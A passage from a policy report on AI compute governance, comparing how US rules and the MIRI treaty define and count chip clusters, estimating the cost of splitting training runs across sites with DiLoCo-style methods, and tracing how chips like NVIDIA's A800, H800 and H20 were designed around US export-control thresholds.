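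### Buildings, campuses, tenants and idle chips

The MIRI treaty treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if a network lets them perform a task together. The table applies this definition and the two American ones to some cases that are hard to classify. Each building or campus in the table holds 60,000 H100s, so it takes two to exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. Any link between them runs at several thousand Gbit/s.

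| Case | Executive Order 14110 | 2024 proposal | MIRI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linked buildings on one campus | Depends on what "data centre" means | One cluster | One cluster |
| Two linked campuses 50 km apart | Two clusters | Probably one cluster | One cluster |
| One building, two tenants with separate networks | Two clusters | Two clusters | One cluster |
| Chips connected but switched off | Counted | Counted | Counted |
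| Chips in storage | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |

Campuses are the case most likely to lead to litigation, because developers often build them in stages. If each building counts as a separate data centre, a company can keep adding buildings without ever owning a reportable cluster under the order. The company has to report when the second building opens if the whole campus counts as one data centre. A rule could settle this by treating everything within a stated distance as one data centre.

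The tenants also make it unclear who has to report. If both used the landlord's network at more than 100 Gbit/s, their machines would form one connected set in one building and would seem to meet the order's test. But neither tenant possesses the whole set, and the landlord may not own any of the chips. The MIRI treaty avoids this question by making the national government responsible for every cluster in its territory. The treaty can therefore count the building as one unit, which also suits inspectors, who visit buildings.

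Counting connected chips that are switched off is reasonable, because their owner can switch them on in minutes. A rule that counted only chips in use would need constant metering, and a company could stay below the threshold by running half its chips at a time. Chips in storage are less urgent to count because someone has to install them before they can run. The MIRI treaty counts them anyway and treats even broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Otherwise an owner could remove chips from the count by declaring them faulty.

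The order and the treaty also make opposite mistakes. Each condition added with "and" gives developers another way to avoid a rule, while each one added with "or" brings in more clusters whose machines never work together. Overcounting is a small problem if the owner only has to file a quarterly form, but a larger one if it has to move its machines.

### Distance, network, owner or task

Distance is the easiest test to verify, because an inspector can measure it on a map and an owner can't change it quickly. But it has little to do with what the chips can do together. Servers in the same building may belong to unrelated companies, and a single company's cluster may extend over three towns. If chips more than 5 km apart count separately, a developer planning a second building has a reason to put it 6 km away. The extra land and cable may cost little compared with meeting burdensome legal obligations.

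A test based on network links comes closer to the technical meaning of a cluster, because chips can't train a model together without exchanging data. But an inspector has to examine equipment and settings to apply it, and an owner can change a connection much faster than it can move a building. The minimum link speed is also hard to choose. Scher and colleagues picked 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so people's home computers would not count as one large cluster. Low-communication training makes any such minimum less effective, because it is designed to let chips train a model together over slow links.

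If the rule adds up all the chips one company owns, the distance and cabling between them don't affect the count. But the rule then combines clusters that may never share a task, and it has to specify how to treat subsidiaries and rented chips. A cloud company might own a million chips that thousands of customers use separately, while a developer that owns no chips could rent 100,000 of those for one model.

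Counting chips together when they work on a common task matches the regulator's concern best. This test combines the chips a developer rents across any number of sites and counts unrelated tenants' chips separately. But there is no common task before training begins, so a regulator can't use the test to decide which hardware to register. Afterwards, the evidence is in logs that the developer controls.

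These tests work better if each is used for a different purpose. A regulator can use distance to define the sites that owners must register, because registration has to happen early and inspectors need an address. When it checks a training run against a threshold, it can then add together the sites that work on a common task. A very fast network link between two registered sites is evidence of a common task, since the owners probably had a reason to install it. A developer then gains little by moving a building 6 km away, because both buildings are registered and their work still counts together.

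### MIRI's plan to consolidate chips

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty coalition led by the United States and China. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to find every set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents in its territory, bring it into a declared site and give the coalition a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections. Members would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the coalition could order it to consolidate further.

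Consolidation could involve more than one site. A large data centre could stay where it is and keep its private owner if it accepted monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take property for this purpose if it paid compensation.

A monitoring threshold of 16 chips would normally create a strong incentive to split clusters, because the treaty bans the most valuable training runs outright. To counter this, the draft prohibits members from breaking up clusters to escape the definition or rotating chips between sites to defeat monitoring, and it counts small sets of chips that work together as one cluster. Governments would also make reasonable efforts to track chip sales so that they notice when someone assembles a new cluster.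 MIRI found in 2026 that limiting speed alone is not enough, and *The Closing Window* suggests also limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, as the treaty's current text does.

The draft sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents partly because smaller clusters would be so hard to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are difficult to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The treaty would therefore depend on sales records, informants and police work to find smaller clusters, for which satellite images and power use help least.

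The paper also considers a staged version, in which governments would bring data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the following 30. Staging keeps the work within inspectors' capacity, but it gives the owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them. It also gives the owner of 12,000 chips a temporary reason to disperse some of them, unless the ban on breaking up clusters applies from the first day.

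### Why require consolidation at all

The main argument for consolidation is that inspectors can't monitor chips they can't find. Today's chips have no trustworthy way to report their activity to a remote inspector, and an owner could refuse to install software that added one. Scher and colleagues therefore think the only workable options at present are to gather the chips in known places or destroy them. They expect secure monitoring hardware to take another two to five years to develop. After that, scattered chips might be monitored remotely, so the case for consolidation could be temporary.

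Each side also has to believe that the other has not kept chips back. The absolute number of unmonitored chips matters here, because 20,000 hidden H100s can train the same model whether they are a tenth or a hundredth of a country's stock. Tracking only new chips would miss those already sold. Voluntary registration would not reassure anyone either, because owners with something to hide would not register.

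A requirement to consolidate compute would apply to an industry that is already fairly concentrated. According to *The Closing Window*, most AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres. But the rest may be hard to reach, because smuggled chips leave few records and governments may refuse to open military data centres to a rival's inspectors. The paper also warns that states that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. Negotiating a treaty could therefore encourage hidden stockpiles that make the treaty harder to enforce.

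The argument also involves deterrence, since other members know where a country's chips are and can threaten to disable them if it breaks the treaty. Scher and colleagues regard this as an advantage, but a government that distrusts its rivals may see the chip locations as a list of targets and hesitate to disclose them.

### Is 16 chips too few?

Critics of the limit point out that 16 H100s, at 50 percent utilisation and 16-bit speed, would need about 2,000 years for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the scale of the largest runs. Models trained at that scale have not caused a catastrophe, so these critics argue that the treaty could safely allow unmonitored sets of 64 chips or more.

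The comparison uses a different compute total from the treaty's training limit of 10^24 FLOP. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 64 H100s would reach that limit in about six months, which is short enough to be practical for a determined group. Anyone who wants a higher chip limit therefore also has to argue for a higher training limit. There is room to argue for one, since the treaty's ban starts at about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and the draft defends this mainly as a safety margin against better algorithms.

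Those algorithms could also make the limit too high. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after two years a model that now takes 16 H100s five years to train would take them under seven months. *The Closing Window* cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year. At that rate, the same model would take about a month after one year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which is probably the most intrusive part of their plan. They are not certain that 16 is low enough even at the start. The version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a note in Article II that 16 is twice the number the book calls clearly safe.

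The burden on ordinary owners is also greater than the draft implies. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals have that many, but a university department might. A standard server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips has a capacity of about 18 H100-equivalents, so one machine is already over the limit. As chips improve, the fixed limit will cover smaller businesses and eventually some enthusiasts unless the coalition raises it, but raising it would shorten the time a banned run takes.

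### Power and seizure

A system that lists every large cluster and can withhold permission to use one would be valuable to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could enable abuse. They argue that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could then control a superintelligent system with little public oversight. They suggest limiting the monitors' authority to narrow purposes and making their work transparent.

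This answer depends on how likely superintelligence is. The comparison may convince readers who expect it soon, but those who doubt it are comparing a new surveillance system with the present situation. The treaty would also concentrate power in two countries, because any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. By MIRI's figures, a run of that size takes a week on two eight-chip H100 servers, so a university in another member country would need two foreign governments' consent for a fairly modest project.

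Consolidated chips are also easier to seize. A government could expel the inspectors and use the declared sites in its own territory for a banned run. With 101,000 H100s in one place, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, leaving other countries little time to respond. Scher and colleagues describe this problem as a short "breakout time", the period between breaking the treaty and completing the dangerous system. They note that if countries dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI models, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough.

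That optimism depends heavily on governments acting within weeks against a state that may have nuclear weapons. Consolidation does ensure that they learn of the seizure at once, whereas a country with scattered chips might train in secret for months. Article V of the draft sets no maximum size for each declared site. A maximum would help against a company or an armed group that took over one site, but much less against a government that seized all its sites together, because it could connect them afterwards. The coalition could gain more time by keeping part of each site's hardware switched off under inspection, but it would lose the services those chips would otherwise provide.

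## What it costs to split training across sites

MIRI's treaty would force owners to gather their chips, but the largest developers mostly do this already without a legal requirement. Their reasons determine how much a developer loses by splitting a training run, which is the subject of the second premise in the argument for fragmentation. The earlier example assumed that splitting wastes 10 percent of the computing. Published experiments allow a rough check of that figure, at least for small models.

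### Why developers gather chips

Large training runs usually rely on data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. After every step the groups average their corrections to the model, and none can start the next step until it has the result. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one set of corrections comes to about 6.5 trillion bits. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a model of this size with steps of 26 seconds. The links between groups had to carry 324 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time. At 127 Gbit/s, the chips spent half their time waiting.

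Memory is another reason each site needs many closely connected chips. At two bytes per parameter, the same model takes up 810 gigabytes, about ten times what an H100 can hold, and training needs several times more for its working data. The chips in each group divide one copy of the model among themselves and exchange intermediate results many times within a single step, which requires the fastest links of all. Low-communication training reduces the traffic between copies but not within one, so each site still needs enough of these chips to hold a whole copy.

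Chips also fail often in large clusters. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 150,000 loses one every three and a half minutes, and in ordinary training a single failure can stop every chip. Having technicians and spare parts at one site makes repairs faster. But frequent failures are also a reason to make groups of chips less dependent on each other, and Google developed a version of low-communication training for this reason.

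### Low-communication training, step by step

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others. Charles and colleagues mostly used 30 steps and tried up to 300.
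3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. An "outer" update applies the average to the starting parameters. It also has momentum, which means that it carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the result and starts the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and training moves it to 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. The decreases of 0.10 and 0.06 average 0.08, so a plain average would set the parameter to 0.92. If earlier rounds also lowered it, momentum lowers it slightly below 0.92.

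With 100 steps per round, the sites training the 405-billion-parameter model exchange updates about every 43 minutes instead of every 26 seconds. In the simulation, a bandwidth of 34 Gbit/s is then enough to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges because each is trained on different text, so the merged model may be worse than one trained with an exchange after every step.

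Later versions need even less bandwidth. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) divide the model into 24 pieces and send one at each step while the chips keep training. They found that compressing the updates from 16 bits per number to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09 percent, but compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. They estimate that eight data centres training a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps need 0.84 Gbit/s to stay 95 percent busy, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training. The lower figure is far below the network speeds in the cluster definitions of Executive Order 14110 and the MIRI treaty.

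Their version also lets sites finish a round at different times. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. It does have to wait briefly before merging, though. When the researchers mixed faster and slower chips and merged updates as soon as any one group reported, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short wait for the other groups raised it to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

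### How much worse the model gets

Charles and colleagues trained models of different sizes, using one, two, four or eight copies of each, and compared their loss with that of models trained the ordinary way on the same amount of text. A positive figure in the table means a worse model.

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
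| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

More copies make the model worse, but the penalty shrinks steadily as models grow to 2.4 billion parameters. In the larger models, two copies beat ordinary training, but a single copy with the same outer update does at least as well, so the gain doesn't come from splitting. The single copy is the fairer comparison because a developer with one site could use that method too. Compared with it, two copies don't raise the loss at 10 billion parameters, and four copies raise it by about 0.5 percent. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight copies raise it by about 1.5 percent.

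These percentages look tiny, but reducing loss takes a lot of compute. In the study, loss falls with roughly the 0.048 power of training compute. To make up for a loss that is 0.48 percent too high, a developer needs

1.0048^(1/0.048) ≈ 1.10

times the compute, or 10 percent more. The same calculation gives about 35 percent more for eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. The steeper scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use gives only 3 and 10 percent. The earlier assumption of 10 percent is therefore reasonable for a run split into a few parts.

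It is less clear whether the penalty keeps shrinking in larger models. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to their smaller models predict that training with four copies would match ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters and beat it at 10 billion. In the actual runs, it did slightly worse at both sizes. The researchers extrapolated the settings for these runs instead of trying many combinations, so better tuning might close the gap.

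Douillard and colleagues report test scores instead of loss. With eight groups and 9 billion parameters, their split model averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2. At 5 billion parameters, the split model's image score was 2.1 points lower, but the gap disappeared when they trained on a trillion tokens instead of 72 billion. After further training of those longer-trained models, the split model scored 18.6 on a knowledge test, against 21.4, but 35.4 on a mathematics test, against 23.8. With differences this large in both directions, single runs probably can't show whether splitting lowers scores by a point or two.

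All these models are small by current standards. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and Google's run, with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, takes about 3 × 10^22. The EU's threshold is more than 300 times higher than either, and the largest runs use about 10^27 FLOP.

### Decoupling without distance

Google's researchers mainly wanted to keep training when chips fail. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds. Ordinary training that could continue without the failed chips spent 58 percent of its chip time on useful work. With eight decoupled groups, the figure was 88 percent, because a failure stopped only one group. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), compares the 88 percent with 27 percent. The 58 percent is a better baseline, because the 27 percent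 matches the paper's result for a system that can't continue on the remaining chips.

For 150,000 chips, closer to the size of today's large clusters, the simulated figures are 88 and 98 percent. This ten-point gain could offset most or all of the extra compute that several copies need. The simulation assumes a failure rate, so the real gain may be smaller. Still, the result gives developers a reason to decouple groups of chips in the same building.

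Developers may have another reason to use DiLoCo at larger scales. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data between chips will limit ordinary training beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, some 20 times the compute of the largest runs. It suggests that processing much more text per step might overcome the limit. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates this better than ordinary training does.

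Once a developer has decoupled its groups, moving them apart takes little extra compute. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups spread over four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight groups in one data centre. Ordinary training over the same links was at least 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning such a run would arrange more bandwidth.

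### One developer or many contributors

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across distant sites; they cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. In decentralised training, a community supplies the chips and no central organisation coordinates them. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the start-up Prime Intellect, though they acknowledge that no project is yet fully decentralised. Epoch AI, however, calls a run "decentralized" even if a single developer would control all the sites.

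For a regulator, the main difference between distributed and fully decentralised training is who is responsible for the run. A distributed run still has a developer that can notify authorities, keep records and pay fines, but a fully decentralised run might have nobody who could stop it or declare its total compute.

Decentralised projects also face harder technical conditions. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits per second. At that speed and 16 bits per number, sending a full set of updates takes about 44 minutes for a 10-billion-parameter model and 30 hours for a 405-billion-parameter one. Compressing the updates to 4 bits per number cuts these times to a quarter. The contributors to INTELLECT-1 synchronised every 38 minutes. The chips in decentralised projects also differ in speed and can drop out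 at any time.

The largest models from such efforts now have far more parameters than INTELLECT-1. Douillard and colleagues cite Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin and colleagues trained in 2026 with contributors connected over the internet. technology24foryou (2026) reports that 0G Labs trained a 107-billion-parameter model on separate clusters with limited bandwidth, a setup that may be closer to distributed training.

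Training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. If Covenant-72B was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Charles and colleagues used, its training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a sixteenth of the EU's threshold and less than a thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs.

Epoch AI finds that decentralised training has grown about twentyfold a year and considers it technically feasible at frontier scale, but doubts that its developers will gather enough compute this decade. Even if decentralised runs keep growing twentyfold a year while frontier runs grow 4.5-fold, closing the 1,600-fold gap described above would take about five years. Such growth would also become very expensive. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading decentralised-training start-ups had raised $145 million in total, roughly the cost of compute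 for a single run of 10^26 FLOP.

Volunteers could supply some chips for free. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and passed 10^18 FLOP/s. That is the raw speed of only about 1,000 H100s, and slow connections would make the chips less useful for training.

### Power, land and idle chips

Leading developers have already trained models across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, citing the developers' own publications, though the distances between the sites are not public. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that the first Gemini model was also trained across several data centres. It also quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10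 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

Developers seem to split training across sites mainly to get enough electricity. According to Kryś and colleagues, the largest training runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. Few places can supply that much power to one customer, and permits for a site that size are hard to get. Several smaller sites can draw power from different regions.

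Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from October 2025, illustrates a 10-gigawatt training run split across about a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Aigazine's *Decentralized AI training* describes the same study's map as a 4,800-kilometre fibre loop connecting 23 power plant sites. Distance adds little delay, since light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres through fibre and a training step can take many seconds. Even across 23 sites, the run would draw about 435 megawatts per site on average, enough for roughly 300,000 H100s, which is about three times the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110.

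Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they turn to splitting training across sites. Its *Power demands of frontier AI training* notes that companies plan to have several sites of that size by 2030. These plans suggest that developers still prefer one large site where they can get enough power.

Google's other practical reasons for using the method, according to Douillard's announcement, are that it can use idle chips wherever they are and combine different generations of hardware in one run. In one experiment, doubling the number of groups for part of a training run made low-communication training finish 25 percent sooner. Ordinary training over distant links finished no sooner, because the extra communication took up the time saved.

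None of these sources describes a developer splitting a training run to avoid regulation. This is weak evidence that none did, since a company would be unlikely to announce that motive. Stronger evidence is that splitting a run would have avoided almost no regulation. The quarterly cluster reports planned in the United States never began, and the EU and American state laws count a model's training compute wherever it takes place.

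### Where splitting is cheap

For a developer that already has several large sites and fast fibre between them, splitting a run two or four ways is probably cheap. The run in the earlier example uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP and costs $280 million. Judging by the measured losses, training it as two copies would add no computing cost, four copies would add about $9 million to $29 million, and eight would add $29 million to $99 million. The eight-copy estimate comes from a 2.4-billion-parameter model and is probably too high for a much larger one. All these figures are extrapolated from runs at least 16,000 times smaller, and they leave out the cost of any extra buildings, staff and network links the developer would need.

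At these costs, a developer would probably split a run only to avoid a ban or a long permit delay. A lower threshold raises the cost because the run has to be split into more parts. A developer with 300,000 H100s needs only three or four parts to bring each below 10^20 FLOP/s. Under MIRI's limit of 16 chips per set, even 1,000 H100s would have to form 63 sets, each with its own copy of the model, which is far more than the 16 copies that Google tested. A formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their results suggests that 64 copies would need about 2.7 times the compute. That is probably too high, because the formula doesn't account for the penalty shrinking in larger models, but nobody has tested so many copies at a comparable scale. Each set would also need enough memory for a whole copy of the model, so the treaty's separate limit on memory matters too.

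Reinforcement learning may be easier to split across sites than pre-training. Much of its compute goes to generating answers, which separate machines can do with little communication. Kryś and colleagues therefore consider post-training particularly suitable for distant sites. Early results are mixed. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that Prime Intellect trained this way, seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, though the training method may be the cause rather than the distance between machines.

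Splitting a training run between sites can bring it closer to a regulatory compute threshold, because any extra training to make up for the split counts toward the run's total compute.

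## Counting chips in export controls

There is much clearer evidence of chip designers designing products around a threshold than of AI developers doing so. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell the fastest AI chips to China, based on numerical limits for each chip. NVIDIA designed several chips to fall just outside those limits. Comparing the chips with the limits shows which features each set of limits restricted and which it didn't.

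### Speed and links, October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

1. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding both directions together and leaving out its connection to working memory.
2. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, came to 4,800 or more.

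Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on the same scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits. Exporters had to use the format that gave the highest score and leave out any gain from sparsity. A year later, the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 didn't specify which format to use or whether to count gains from sparsity.

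NVIDIA's A100 scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 GB/s, so it needed a licence. In November 2022 NVIDIA announced the A800, which calculated just as fast but had links of 400 GB/s. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100, with links of 400 GB/s instead of 900. It scored 15,832, more than three times the limit, but needed no licence because its links were slower than 600 GB/s.

The condition had a sensible purpose, since chips with slow links are less useful for training a large model together. But a developer can partly make up for slow links with better software. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) describes training on 2,048 H800s, with 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 percent, set aside for communication. Some of that communication work would have been necessary on H100s too, so the slower links account for only part of the 15 percent.

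The rule also covered some chips made abroad with American technology, so Chinese designers that relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had a reason to adjust their products. The Financial Times reported in November 2022 that the start-up Biren had lowered the stated link speed of its BR100 chip from 640 to 576 GB/s.

### Total processing performance and density, October 2023

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on links. It kept the speed measure with a clearer definition and a new name, total processing performance (TPP), and added a measure called performance density:

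TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The 2 is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. The area includes only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by attaching a cheap piece of older silicon.

The limits for data-centre chips going to China were as follows.

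| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notify the bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notify the bureau, which has 25 days to object |

The bureau wanted to stop customers from buying many small chips that together matched a restricted one. A limit on performance density helps prevent this because density stays the same when a designer divides a chip. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 on an area of 814 square millimetres, or 19.4 per square millimetre. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958 but the same density, so it would still need a licence. A piece would have to be about a tenth of the original for its TPP to fall below 1,600, and it would then need its own memory, packaging and links.

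The next table uses NVIDIA's specifications, except that the H20's figures come partly from analysts' reports. TPP and density are calculated from them.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2,039 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2,039 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Licence | Licence |
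| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Free | Free |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that NVIDIA had designed its chips for China around the condition on links. Dropping that condition was enough to cover the A800 and H800, because both exceed a TPP of 4,800. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the density limit to catch the two chips, although it was not needed for that. A summary from the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the limit's purpose as preempting future workarounds.

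NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, was just under the new limits. Its TPP was 1.3 percent below 2,400. At 2,400 or more, it would have needed a notification because its density was above 1.6. Its density was 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. NVIDIA also adapted a gaming chip, the RTX 4090, to stay under the limits. Gaming chips were not restricted if their TPP was below 4,800, but the original 4090 had a TPP of about 5,300. The version for China, the 4090 D, had fewer active processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

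The density limit made it expensive to divide compute among more chips. The H20 reportedly used as much silicon as an H100 but calculated only 15 percent as fast, so a buyer needed almost seven H20s to match one H100. But the rules no longer restricted the links between chips, so NVIDIA could restore their speed to 900 GB/s. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, because neither rule limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory.

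Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is answering users, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, an H20 can read them all about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 is roughly 20 percent faster for a single user. When a chip serves many users at once, each read produces a token for every user, and processing speed eventually becomes the limit. This happens at about 37 users on an H20 and 295 on an H100, so a busy service can produce nearly seven times as many tokens on the H100. This calculation ignores the memory each conversation takes up, and including it would favour the H20. The 2023 limits were therefore much stricter for training than for inference.

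### Memory limits and the H200

In December 2024 the United States began to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in AI chips, under a new rule described in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The rule made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, but the H20 already came with its memory installed. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA it also needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip with matching memory or link bandwidth. By that summer the government had changed course and said it would grant such licences.

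The Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its policy further with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January. Exporters still need a licence to sell these chips to China. The bureau used to presume it would refuse applications, but it now considers them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. NVIDIA's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20. That is about right for processing speed, but the H200's memory bandwidth is only 20 percent higher.

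According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Its TPP is 1 percent below the limit, closer than the H20's was. But AMD released the chip more than a year before the rule, which lists it as an example. The bureau probably chose the limit to fit the chip, and a product just below a threshold is evidence of avoidance only if its designer knew the threshold when designing it.

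The 2026 rule also removes most of the reason to design a chip for China. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter has to explain any changes to its specifications. Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what customers in the United States have received, so a model sold only in China can't be shipped at all. Dividing a product into several models doesn't raise the total allowed, because each model is limited to half of its own U.S. shipments.

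The rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. The testing guards against false specifications but does not prevent a buyer from joining the chips into a very large cluster after delivery.

### Huawei's systems of weaker chips

Limits on individual chips do not restrict how many of them a buyer can connect. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis estimated its speed at about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits, compared with 1.8 × 10^17 for NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips. Each Huawei chip is less than a third as fast as each NVIDIA chip, and Huawei's system draws almost four times as much power as NVIDIA's.

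The 910C's specifications suggest that this was not consolidation in response to the chip limits. Its TPP is about 12,500, far above the 4,800 limit. A company designing around the limit would have stayed below it, as NVIDIA did with the H20. Huawei had no reason to stay below it, because a chip made and sold inside China does not need an American export licence.

Limits on manufacturing explain the design better. Separate controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Chinese factories have to use older processes that fit less computing power onto each chip. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily in June 2025 that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones and that it compensated partly by clustering them. NVIDIA's linked systems have also grown, from eight chips to 72, so some of the growth in Huawei's systems would probably have happened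 anyway.

The chip limits still contributed indirectly, because Chinese companies that couldn't buy NVIDIA's best chips had more reason to accept a power-hungry alternative. Cheap electricity makes that easier. But the supply of chips limits this approach, since grouping more of them into each system doesn't increase the total. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. If all of them were 910Cs, they would fill about 520 CloudMatrix systems, with a combined capacity of about 158,000 H100-equivalents.

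### Computer exports in the 1990s

Connecting permitted computers together had already undermined an earlier American export limit. In the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed, which the government measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without a licence, and computers of up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there.

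The government drew heavily on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. They argued that a useful limit must be above the speed of machines that the government can't control because they are small, cheap and sold in large numbers, but below the speed that important military applications need. If the uncontrollable machines become fast enough for those applications, no limit will work. They estimated that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995 and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, later criticised the study for offering little empirical evidence that such machines were beyond control.

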